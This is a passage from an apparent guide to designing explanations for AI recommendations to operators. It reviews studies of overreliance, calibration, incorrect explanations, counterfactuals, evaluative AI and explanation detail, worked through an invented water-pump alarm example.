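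Stated confidence also had a strong effect. Participants gave the highest estimates when the text began with "I am sure", lower ones with "I am somewhat sure", and the lowest with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues varied these phrases regardless of how confident the model was, so participants were relying on wording that, in this part of the experiment, contained no information about whether the answer was right.

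Phrases such as "I am sure" become useful when they match the probability that the model assigns to its answer. Those probabilities separated right from wrong answers 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 59% to 60% for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the trials in which the wording matched the model's confidence, people's estimates separated right from wrong answers better than they had with ordinary explanations. An operator can't tell from the phrase alone whether it matches the model's probability, so the designer has to check this before displaying it.

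### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues also varied whether Theta's answers came with three clickable sources. The table gives the percentage of answers that participants agreed with.

| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

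Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is what a format that operators can judge should do.

Most of this benefit depends on people opening the links, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time. Those who had sources but didn't open any were correct 24.2% of the time, compared with 19.5% when there were no sources. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the gap probably overstates the effect of clicking. Several participants also wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. That worked out well in this experiment because the links were real and mostly accurate, but a broken or irrelevant link might reassure an operator just as much.

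Whether to show an explanation along with the sources depends partly on how often the system is right. Theta was right half of the time, and participants' overall accuracy was 52.6% with sources alone and 51.5% with both. If people reacted in the same way to a system that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 69% with sources alone and 74% with both. Adding the explanation would improve their accuracy once the system was right more than about 57% of the time. People would probably react differently to a better system, so these figures are only illustrative. They also count every mistake as equally serious.

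An internal contradiction is one of the better cues that an answer is wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the explanations for right answers did. One of the three stated that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Some of this difference may come from the questions themselves, since only three had contradictory explanations. The absence of a contradiction is weak reassurance, because nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had none.

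### The system's record

The system's past accuracy does indicate how likely its recommendations are to be right, but only on average. In the pump example, the system gives the right recommendation for 860 of 1,000 alarms (86%), but it is right in 70% of the alarms where it recommends shutting down and 97% of those where it recommends carrying on. An operator who knows only the overall figure will trust recommendations to shut down too much and recommendations to carry on too little.

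Knowing the separate figures can also mislead an operator. A record of 70% sounds poor, and an operator who has sat through many needless shutdowns may start to ignore the recommendation, even though following it still costs less on average.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI. Participants adopted less of the AI's bias when they were warned about its errors. However, a general warning doesn't show which recommendations are wrong. Jabbour and colleagues' biased models illustrate the difficulty, because a model can make errors for one group of patients and still have a good record overall.

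### When the explanation itself is wrong

An inaccurate explanation can lead people to reject a correct recommendation. Nourani and colleagues asked 160 online workers to answer 20 questions about activities in cooking videos. One group worked alone, and three groups had help from a system that was right 80% of the time. Of those three, one received no explanations, one received accurate explanations, and one received explanations that the researchers had deliberately made inaccurate.

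People given accurate explanations made fewer errors than those given AI support without explanations, while people given inaccurate explanations made more, even compared with those who had no AI. The group with inaccurate explanations also agreed with the system less often and took less time than the group without explanations, which suggests they were quick to dismiss its answers. Yet their estimates of the system's overall accuracy did not differ significantly from those of the other groups. They seem to have rejected particular answers because the explanations looked bad, without concluding that the system was less accurate overall.

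In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, explanations for wrong answers made people agree more. This is probably because people could compare the explanation of a video with the video, but knew too little about the facts in Theta's text to notice its errors. An error can make operators doubt an explanation only if they can notice it.

Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, combined right and wrong explanations with right and wrong advice. Their 136 participants, most with some knowledge of birds, each identified 12 birds from photographs. They answered first, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation and could change their own. As the explanation, some participants read a sentence about the bird's features, while others saw three similar photographs without labels. The AI was right about six of the birds. The explanations were correct for half of the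 birds it got right and half of those it got wrong.

In this study, "correct" meant that the explanation matched the species the AI had named. If the AI named the wrong species, a correct explanation accurately described that species and so supported the wrong answer. The researchers used a quiz to sort the participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts.

| Participants and explanation | Right on their own | Right after AI advice and explanation |
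|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, text | 6% | 46% |
| Non-experts, photographs | 8% | 43% |
| Experts, text | 48% | 57% |
| Experts, photographs | 46% | 55% |

The AI alone scored 50%, so the experts achieved complementary performance and the non-experts did not. No group received the AI's advice without an explanation, so the experts' gain can't be attributed to the explanations. Non-experts also did worse when the explanation was incorrect. With photographs, their accuracy was 49.3% when the explanation was correct and 36.7% when it was incorrect. The gap was smaller with text, where their accuracy was 48.8% and 42.9%, respectively.

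Incorrect explanations can harm later decisions as well as the current one. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter* (2026) describes an experiment in which people classified buildings by architectural style with an AI that gave written explanations. Incorrect explanations lowered people's accuracy during the task and left them worse at it when they later worked alone. This is a particular concern for trainees, who may learn a false rule from the system and apply it for years.

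### What experts notice

Operators with domain knowledge can compare an explanation with what they already know. An experienced birder, for example, knows how males and females of a species differ and where the species lives. In the bird study, experts were better than non-experts at keeping a right answer when the AI contradicted it.

Even so, the photographs had a large effect on them. When experts started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photographs didn't match the species the AI named, but only 29% of the time if all three did. The experts apparently took three matching photographs as strong evidence, although the photographs showed only what the wrong species looks like. The text explanations did not produce this pattern.

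An explanation that didn't match the AI's answer could reveal the correct one. The AI misidentified one Tennessee warbler as an orange-crowned warbler, but the three photographs in its explanation all showed Tennessee warblers. Spitzer and colleagues counted this explanation as incorrect, yet it would have helped anyone who could recognise the birds. A non-expert would have seen three birds that looked like the one in question and had a reason to accept the AI's answer.

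The same alertness leads experts to reject sound advice. In another case, the AI correctly named a Nashville warbler, but the photographs showed a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart. A birder who sees that these are the wrong species may reject the correct identification because the explanation is faulty. Experts who had started with a wrong answer were less likely to switch to the AI's right one when the photographs didn't match it. Mismatched photographs also made non-experts less likely to switch, by 26 percentage points, so people could be put off by the mismatch without knowing the species' names. Overall, experts switched to right advice less often than non-experts did.

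Inconsistency among the photographs was a poor reason to doubt the advice in this experiment. Among the incorrect explanations, the three photographs were inconsistent with each other in 90% of cases where the advice was right and in 40% of cases where it was wrong. The researchers picked the cases by hand, so a working system might show a different pattern. They also used different birds for the correct and incorrect explanations, so some of the effects may reflect how hard those birds were to identify.

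Experience doesn't always prevent overreliance. Nourani and colleagues cite an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues in which explanations helped people unfamiliar with a task but led those who knew it better to defer to the system. Some experts may have little use for an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when the system also highlighted parts of the scan. The last increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

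An experienced operator at the water plant might see a recommendation to shut down a pump because of bearing wear and remember that a technician replaced the bearing last week. The operator is right to doubt the explanation, but another fault may be causing the high vibration, so the mistake about the bearing is not enough reason to keep the pump running.

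## Choose what the explanation says

A designer should start from the questions operators are likely to ask, because different questions need different kinds of explanation. For example, an experienced operator who remembers that a new bearing was installed last week wants to know whether the system took it into account. A trainee may only want to know what usually happens after a given type of alarm.

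Another alarm at the invented water plant makes the kinds of explanation easier to compare. The pump's vibration is 7.4 millimetres per second and its bearing temperature is 92°C. The system counts vibration above 7.0 and temperature above 80°C as high, and it recommends shutting the pump down. It relies on the same 1,000 past alarms as before, described here in more detail.

| Readings | Past alarms | Faulty pumps | Chance of a fault |
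|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration and temperature both high | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| Only vibration high | 180 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Only temperature high | 320 | 8 | 2.5% |
| Neither high | 100 | 2 | 2% |

Shutting down costs less on average when the chance of a fault is above 9.1%, so the system recommends it only when both readings are high. The next table lists seven ways to explain the recommendation.

| Content | Operator's question | Text on the screen |
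|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which readings led to this? | High vibration adds 25 points to the chance of a fault. High temperature adds 15. |
| Rule | When does the system recommend this? | Vibration above 7.0 and temperature above 80: shut down. |
| Similar past cases | What happened in cases like this one? | Of the ten most similar alarms, seven came from faulty pumps. |
| Counterfactual explanation | What would have changed the recommendation? | With vibration at 7.0 or below, the recommendation would have been to carry on. |
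| Contrastive explanation | Why shut down now, when Monday's advice was to carry on? | On Monday the temperature was 74. Today it is 92. |
| Written rationale | What is the case for shutting down? | Vibration and temperature are both high, which is typical of a worn bearing. Running on could damage the shaft. |
| Evidence for and against | How well does my own idea fit the facts? | Worn bearing. For: high vibration, high temperature. Against: new bearing last week. Loose sensor. For: vibration jumped within a second. Against: temperature is high too. |

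### Feature attribution

SHAP, the method that Guo, Wu and colleagues adapted, divides the gap between the system's estimate for this case and its average estimate. The system estimates a 30% chance of a fault for the average alarm and 70% for this one, so SHAP divides 40 points between the two readings.

The software works out what the estimate would be if it knew only some of the readings, then records how far the estimate moves when it learns one more. A reading's share is a weighted average of those moves, called its Shapley value:

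φᵢ = Σ over S of { |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! } × { v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) }

Here n is the number of readings, S is any group of readings that leaves out reading i, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the estimate from that group alone. The factorials give equal weight to every order in which the system could learn the readings.

With only vibration known, the chance of a fault is 50%, because 290 of the 580 alarms with high vibration came from faulty pumps. With only temperature known, it is 40% (288 of 720). Adding vibration first raises the estimate by 20 points, from 30% to 50%. Adding it second raises the estimate by 30 points, from 40% to 70%. Vibration's share is the average of the two, 25 points. For temperature, the increases are 10 and 20 points, so its share is 15. The two shares add up to the full 40-point rise from 30% to 70%.

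An operator can infer that vibration moved the estimate more than temperature did. But according to the records, the chance of a fault with normal vibration would have been 2.5%, not the 45% that comes from subtracting vibration's 25 points. The attribution also doesn't show whether the reading is accurate, so a loose sensor that produced the same reading would get the same 25 points.

Attributions can also mislead in less obvious ways. If the plant fits a second vibration sensor that duplicates the first, the two will share the attribution, and each will look less important than the original did. With forty readings, the software can't count past alarms for every combination, so it usually fills in the "unknown" readings with values from other cases. This can create combinations that no real pump would produce, and the attribution then depends partly on how the system responds to them.

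### Rules and similar past cases

MYCIN could print a rule because it had just used that rule. For an opaque model, software has to search for a rule that describes how the model behaves around the current case. The Anchor method starts with a rule that has no conditions and adds them one at a time. It tests each candidate rule by varying the other inputs at random and measuring how often the recommendation stays the same. It stops when that share is high enough, such as 95%.

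In the pump example, "vibration above 7.0" fails the test because the recommendation changes whenever the temperature is normal. Adding "temperature above 80" brings the share to 100%, so an operator can infer that the system will recommend a shutdown whenever both conditions hold. However, operators may misread "correct 100% of the time" as meaning that every pump that meets both conditions is faulty, when 30% of them are sound. A rule also doesn't show how far a reading is past the threshold, so a vibration of 7.1 looks the same as a vibration of 15.

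Showing similar past cases gives the operator information about the pumps themselves. The software describes each case as a list of numbers, measures how far every past case is from the current one, and shows what happened in the nearest ones. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that generates its advice from similar cases. The system finds the 100 most similar points in other patients' stays, groups them by the treatment the patient received, and calculates the share of each group who died in hospital. It then recommends the treatment with the lowest share of deaths.

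In the records of 6,928 patients, the system's choices were associated with better outcomes than the physicians' choices. That advantage disappeared among patients for whom the plausible treatments differed widely, the cases where a physician would most want help. Past outcomes also depend on how physicians chose treatments. If physicians give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, those drugs will tend to have high death rates even if they work.

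The number of cases also matters. If seven of ten similar alarms were faults, the true rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%. How the software selects the cases can matter even more. Some tools show only past cases that received the same output, so the operator would see ten earlier recommendations to shut down and might mistake them for ten confirmations that shutting down is right. Cases that match on every recorded reading can still differ in something the system doesn't record, such as a new bearing.

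### Counterfactual and contrastive explanations

To produce a counterfactual explanation, software looks for the smallest change to the inputs that flips the output:

x* = the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the set of current readings, x′ is an altered set, f gives the recommendation and d measures the distance between two sets of readings. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this approach in 2017.

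The pump's readings are in different units, so the designer might divide each change by how much that reading usually varies, say 2 for vibration and 10 for temperature. Lowering vibration from 7.4 to 7.0 is then a change of 0.4/2 = 0.2, while lowering temperature from 92 to 80 is a change of 12/10 = 1.2. The software reports the vibration change because it is smaller. With a different measure of distance, the software could report the temperature change instead, and the operator wouldn't know the designer had made this choice.

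This explanation helps operators spot a recommendation that depends on a narrow margin. If the vibration sensor is only accurate to within half a millimetre per second, the operator has a good reason to take another reading. Slowing the pump until vibration drops to 7.0 would change the recommendation but leave the fault in place, so the operator should not treat that as a solution.

A contrastive explanation gives the reason the system produced one output rather than another. The software compares the case with an alternative, such as a past alarm or the runner-up option, and lists only the differences that affected the output. This keeps the explanation short but leaves out everything the two cases have in common. For example, if vibration was high both on Monday and today but temperature differed, the explanation would list only temperature, and a new operator might conclude that temperature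 alone determines the output.

### Written rationales

A written rationale justifies the recommendation in ordinary sentences. The designer can write templates in advance and have the software fill in the readings, or have a language model put the results of another explanation method into words. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, for example, Kornowicz (2024) used GPT-4o to turn SHAP values into text.

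The text can easily go beyond what the system computed. The rationale for the pump mentions a worn bearing, but the system only estimates the chance of a fault and can't distinguish a worn bearing from a bent shaft. An operator who knows the bearing is new might reject the recommendation because of that detail. Fluent text can also encourage overreliance, as the narratives in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues seem to have done.

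### Which kinds people find easy, and which they like

Haag's pooled results gave no good reason to prefer one kind of explanation for accuracy, but some kinds may still take more effort to use than others. For *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, Herm (2023) recruited 271 prospective physicians and analysed the answers of 246. Participants judged whether chest X-rays showed COVID-19. They saw one X-ray with each kind of explanation and one with no explanation, and rated their mental effort from 1 to 7 after each.

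| Explanation | Median effort | Right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 72.6 seconds |
| How the model works in general | 5 | 55% | 51.7 seconds |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 65% | 49.8 seconds |
| Similar cases | 4 | 68% | 60.1 seconds |
| Contrastive | 3 | 81% | 38.9 seconds |
| Feature attribution | 2 | 87% | 34.5 seconds |

These differences are far larger than any in Haag's data, but there are two reasons for caution. Without an explanation, participants did no better than chance, although the model was right about 96% of the time. They clearly weren't following its answer, so the explanations may have helped mostly by revealing it. Each kind of explanation also came with only two possible X-rays, one infected and one healthy. A physician checked that the tasks were equally hard, but some of the differences could still come from the images.

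Herm did not test whether participants could spot wrong advice, and suspects that the simplest explanations encourage overreliance. The results are therefore evidence about which explanations people can use, but not about which ones they can judge.

Researchers have often assumed that people prefer contrastive explanations and selective ones, which give only a few of the causes, because that is how people explain things to each other. Ahn and Alikhani (2025) tested this in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* with 698 US adults. Each read about one automated decision, such as a refused loan or a film recommendation, and ranked six explanations of it. One gave all the causes. The others were a counterfactual, a comparison with someone who got the opposite outcome, a comparison with the person's own past, and two comparisons with people who got the same outcome.

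Overall, participants preferred the complete explanation and found it the most understandable, useful and trustworthy. For the loan refusal, however, the counterfactual and the comparison with a successful applicant were the most popular. For a driving app that predicted a late arrival, the comparison with the driver's usual journey did about as well as the complete explanation. Some participants chose an explanation because it named a factor they already believed was decisive, with comments such as "income matters".

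More complicated counterfactuals are not clearly better. Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues asked 280 people to rate explanations of a credit-risk model (*An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, 2024). Plain explanations had the form "because X, the prediction is P". Counterfactuals gave a different X that would have changed the prediction. Complex counterfactuals added an "even if" clause with a change that would not have affected it.

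About 75% of participants found the counterfactuals understandable, compared with about 70% for each of the other types. Over half thought the complex counterfactuals had enough detail, compared with about 40% for the others. Adding features made plain explanations easier to understand but made complex counterfactuals harder to understand. Liedeker and colleagues also had to discard counterfactuals that no applicant could act on, such as those that required becoming younger.

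Neither of these rating studies measured decisions, and Ahn and Alikhani's participants took the role of the person affected by the decision. A counterfactual suits a refused loan applicant, who wants to know how to get the loan next time, but an operator has to decide whether the refusal is right.

### Miller's proposal to drop the recommendation

Every explanation described so far, apart from evidence for and against, supports or describes a recommendation the system has already made. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues against starting from a recommendation, because it makes people fixate on one option and its explanation then gives them reasons to accept it. Even a contrastive explanation usually covers only why the alternatives are wrong. An operator who disagrees gets no help judging whether another option is better.

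In Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, the operator chooses which options to examine, and the system gives the evidence for and against each one. The system may rule out unlikely options, but it doesn't necessarily recommend any of the rest. Miller's example is a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses. The screen highlights the three likely ones, and the clinician opens basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The system then shows the evidence for that diagnosis (the lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and position on the back) and the evidence against it (its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour). *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind, which takes its evidence from features of the image.

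Miller bases the proposal on studies of how experts decide. Experts tend to think of a few likely options by intuition, then look for evidence on each. In one study Miller cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. Those who quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

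Miller limits the proposal to fairly rare decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. One drawback is that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. Another is that weighing several options probably takes at least as much mental effort as considering one recommendation.

A common way to calculate the evidence is the weight of evidence, which compares how often a fact occurs when a hypothesis is true with how often it occurs when the hypothesis is false:

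woe(h | xᵢ) = log { P(xᵢ | h) / P(xᵢ | not h) }

A positive weight supports hypothesis h, and a negative weight counts against it. Among the past alarms, vibration was high for 290 of the 300 faulty pumps (97%) and 290 of the 700 sound ones (41%). The ratio of these percentages is 2.33, and its natural logarithm, the weight, is 0.85. For high temperature, the ratio is 1.56 and the weight is 0.44. The designer can add these weights to the logarithm of the starting odds of 3 to 7. The total corresponds to a 61% chance of a fault.

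According to the records, the chance is 70%. The sum is too low because adding the weights treats the readings as independent, but healthy pumps rarely have high vibration and high temperature together. Operators may also count the items on each side and overlook their weights, or forget that the true cause might not be among the hypotheses.

### Tests of the proposal

The first controlled test supported Miller. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without the prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

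| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was right | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Average time for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82% | 74% | 17.9 minutes |
| Evidence for a hidden prediction | 59% | 54% | 18.6 minutes |
| Evidence on every price | 76% | 53% | 18.1 minutes |

Showing people evidence on every price widened the gap between their agreement with right and wrong predictions from 8 points to 22, which suggests that they could better judge the model's output. Their probability estimates were also more accurate, with an average error of 0.27 on a scale where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.29 for people who saw the prediction and 0.30 for people who saw evidence for a prediction that was hidden from them.

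The benefit depends on the model being wrong fairly often. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right more than about 76% of the time, they would reject more right predictions than wrong ones. The evidence could also be wrong. For one house that had sold for a high price, all the evidence on display favoured a medium price, and everyone chose medium.

Kornowicz got a less encouraging result with 375 people, who each estimated the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Those in the evaluative group could press a button to see the evidence for or against. Their average error was the highest of the five groups, at 0.230, while the group that saw only a recommendation had the lowest, at 0.173. With so few decisions per person, the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15), but the study showed no sign of the improvement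 that Le and colleagues found.

Many participants also made limited use of the evidence, and only 57 of the 91 in the evaluative group opened both sides in every round. When asked how they had decided, people without AI support mentioned an average of 3.1 of the individual's characteristics, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative group. The evidence may therefore have replaced some of the evaluative group's own thinking, which Miller had hoped to avoid.

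Participants in the evaluative group spent 51.7 seconds on each decision, compared with 41.2 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. Those who saw both a recommendation and the evidence took 57.2 seconds, so the extra time seems to come from reading the evidence, not from lacking a recommendation. That would also explain why Le and colleagues found no difference in time, since all of their groups had evidence to read. Scores on the NASA Task Load Index hardly differed between Kornowicz's groups.

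A later experiment found a larger slowdown. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Participants who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation, and were no more accurate. If operators at the water plant also took about 20 seconds longer per alarm, 1,000 alarms would take them about five and a half extra hours.

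Benk and Miller argue that recommendations changed how people decided, even though accuracy stayed the same. Participants who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present. Those who had AI support without a recommendation kept a threshold close to that of people with no AI support. Expertise made no difference to this shift. The shift isn't necessarily harmful, because participants started out very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and the recommendations may have brought them closer to a neutral threshold. At the water plant, where a missed fault costs ten times as much as a needless shutdown, operators should act on fairly weak evidence of a fault anyway.

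Studies of clinicians have tested related ideas, though none let the clinicians ask for evidence about their own hypotheses. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 trauma clinicians simulated emergencies with a time limit. A summary of the patient's information plus a recommendation raised the odds of a correct decision to 1.8 times the odds without support. The summary alone raised them to 1.26 times, but that increase could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two kinds of support. Neither kind slowed decisions.

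The recommendation probably explains only part of the better result. It appeared at the end of each case, and in 134 of 408 decisions clinicians had moved on before it appeared. The display was the same in both conditions until that point, yet of the answers clinicians settled on before then, 64% were right in the cases that would end with a recommendation, compared with 55% in the cases with the summary alone.

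Sivaraman and colleagues compared ways of giving advice in six complex sepsis cases. They randomly assigned 228 critical care physicians to see a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Physicians chose one of the best treatments in 56.3% of decisions with a single recommendation, 47.9% with options to consider, 42.9% with options to avoid, and 47.1% with no advice. Only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant.

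Physicians who always followed the single recommendation would have chosen one of the best treatments only 31.8% of the time. Many instead adjusted it, for example by keeping the recommended amount of fluid but changing the use of blood-pressure drugs, and these adjusted plans were often better. Several said that a recommendation they disagreed with had made them think harder about the patient. These results suggest that recommendations do not simply cause fixation, at least among experts who know enough to improve on bad advice.

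The physicians' comments also suggest that people don't always want evidence more than answers. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people to choose between an adviser who gives answers and one who critiques their ideas, only three chose the first. But 23 of the physicians who saw options to avoid said they would rather be told what to do, and one who saw several options to consider found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the most direct advice first and letting physicians open the alternatives.

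## Set the amount of detail

Each fact in an explanation gives the operator more information for judging the recommendation, but also more to read and remember. At the water plant, the explanation of one alarm could be as short as "high vibration" or as long as the full record of 1,000 past alarms. An operator can't judge the recommendation from two words, and doesn't have time to read the full record while a pump may be failing.

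### Why detail has a cost

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory, though later estimates are often nearer four. An item can be a chunk, a group of things the person already knows as a unit. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. An experienced operator may recognise high vibration with high temperature as one familiar pattern, while a trainee has to keep two facts in mind.

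Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller began developing in the 1980s, sorts load by its source. Intrinsic load comes from the problem itself, such as having to weigh two readings against the consequences of each possible mistake. Extraneous load comes from the display, as when an operator has to remember a reading of 7.4 while opening another screen to find the limit. Germane load is the effort of learning something lasting, such as why a worn bearing gets hot. Researchers disagree about whether germane load is a separate kind, but the three categories help a designer decide what to cut.

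Extraneous load is the safest to reduce. Printing the limit next to the reading saves the operator a search without removing any information. Intrinsic load falls only if the software takes over part of the problem, for example by combining both readings into a single probability of a fault. The operator then has less to work out, but also has less opportunity to notice a bad reading. The effort of learning is worth keeping, but a trainee can study the explanation after an alarm instead of during it.

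A designer can also measure extraneous load separately. *Embedded vs. Situated* (2026), a study of displays that guide people through facial muscle training, measured this load with three statements that participants rated from 1 to 7. One was that the visualization "made it difficult to recognize information and link it to the task". Ratings like these measure the load caused by the display more directly than a NASA Task Load Index score does.

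### Five meanings of "more detail"

Designers who argue about whether an explanation is too detailed often mean different things by "detailed". A designer could add detail to the pump explanation in at least five ways.

| Measure | What it counts | A way to increase it for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Separate facts or causes | Add flow and pressure to the two readings |
| Length | Words or lines | Describe the same two readings in a paragraph |
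| Depth of reasoning | Steps between the readings and the recommendation | Explain how the chance of a fault and the two costs lead to a shutdown |
| Completeness | How much of the system the explanation covers | Add where the past alarms came from |
| Exactness | How closely each statement matches what the system does | Replace "vibration is high" with "vibration is above 7.0" |

An explanation's length, exactness and completeness can vary independently. The rule "vibration above 7.0 and temperature above 80: shut down" has nine words, yet it is exact and covers every case in which the system recommends a shutdown. A long paragraph about bearing wear could be inexact and incomplete.

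*New theory on explanatory completeness* describes work by Joanna Korman and a colleague, who propose that an explanation seems complete when its causes and effects fit into one connected model. "A worn bearing is causing both the vibration and the heat" will probably seem more complete than a list of the vibration and heat readings. But the plant's system never identified a worn bearing, so this explanation is less exact than the list.

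### Completeness and exactness in a music recommender

In the early 2010s, commercial recommenders usually kept explanations very short. The music service Pandora, for example, used a single sentence to explain why it had chosen a song. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, tested whether such simplicity helped people understand a recommender. They separated an explanation's completeness ("the whole truth") from its soundness, or exactness ("nothing but the truth").

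Their recommender first searched about 200,000 listeners for the 15 whose tastes were closest to the participant's, and picked artists based on what those 15 listened to. It then ran each artist's popular songs through 100 decision trees (branching series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness) and chose the songs that most trees predicted the participant would like.

The 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, listened to up to eight songs. Paper sheets explained the recommendations. After each song, a researcher asked why the participant thought the system had recommended it. The most exact sheets described the set of decision trees the system actually used. Less exact sheets described a single tree that approximated the set, or just one test on one feature. More complete sheets showed more of the similar listeners, and the most complete also included a diagram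 of the whole process.

| Completeness | Exactness | What Kulesza and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores for understanding, and the most trust in the explanations |
| High | Low | The best balance of perceived benefit to effort, but the three lowest trust scores |
| Medium | Medium | Most scores for understanding near the bottom |
| Low | High | Some of the worst scores for understanding |

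The researchers had expected the medium version to do best. Exact explanations without broader context seem to have drawn people into detail they couldn't use. Participants who got the most exact sheets voiced uncertainty or asked for more information an average of 7.0 times, compared with 3.3 times for the others. Among participants who had the diagram, those with the most exact sheets looked at it an average of 0.8 times, compared with 1.4 times for those with the simplest sheets.

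Every participant got a full list of the information the recommender used, yet each of them at some point assumed that it used something else, such as the tone of the singer's voice. An operator at the water plant could similarly assume that the system accounts for a bearing installed last week. The note "maintenance history not included" would probably prevent that mistake better than a list of everything the system uses.

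Each version had only four or five participants, so these differences are suggestive at best. The participants also had up to two hours, and the researchers scored how well they understood the recommender. An operator can understand a recommender better without making better decisions. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that shorter explanations are clearer, but it offers little guidance on how much an operator should read during an alarm.

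### New concepts cost more time than extra lines

Lage and colleagues measured how much time different kinds of complexity added. They recruited 900 people online for six experiments and analysed the results of the 367 who met the inclusion criteria, mainly by passing practice questions. The questions were about the food preferences and medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The explanations were sets of rules, for example that a calm alien wants dairy or vegetables. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check one, or to say whether a change in the alien's situation would affect it.

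| Change to the rules | Extra time per question |
|---|---|
| One more new concept | About 6 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's conclusion | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds, which could be chance |

A new concept was a combination of conditions that the reader had to work out before applying a rule. Readers took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the combination had its own name and definition than when the conditions were written out inside the rules. At the water plant, this favours writing "vibration and temperature are both high" over defining a "bearing stress state" and then reporting that the pump is in it. This doesn't apply to terms that operators use every day, because they already think of each one as a single unit.

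Concepts and lines are less comparable than they appear in the table, because Lage and colleagues designed the questions so that participants had to work through every concept but could skip lines that didn't apply. A line that operators must read in full would probably take more than a second.

None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. The instructions put accuracy before speed, so participants could take longer and still get the answer right. The same complexity might lead to mistakes when operators have to decide quickly.

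### Showing the model can hide a large mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people know when to follow it. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula that gave each feature a weight. Each extra bathroom, for instance, added $350,000 to the predicted price.

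Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. The formula used either two features or eight. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and everyone got the same predicted price for each test apartment except one. This design separated the effect of showing the formula from the effect of giving better advice.

In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the weights of the two-feature formula were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they didn't follow it more closely than people with the eight-feature formula and no visible weights followed theirs (p = 0.5). Following it more closely would have made them more accurate on average.

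The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the formula priced it far too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected this error less than those who couldn't, staying closer to the inflated price (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with prices scaled down to resemble those in the rest of the United States, produced the same result.

The difference did not appear in the third experiment, in which people estimated all the prices before seeing the model. The 2021 version of the paper offers two explanations. Estimating first may have helped people notice the odd apartment before the weights could distract them. Or people in the earlier experiments may have stuck to their own guesses of what the model would predict. Those who saw the weights guessed the model's prediction more accurately, and because that prediction was too high, so were their guesses.

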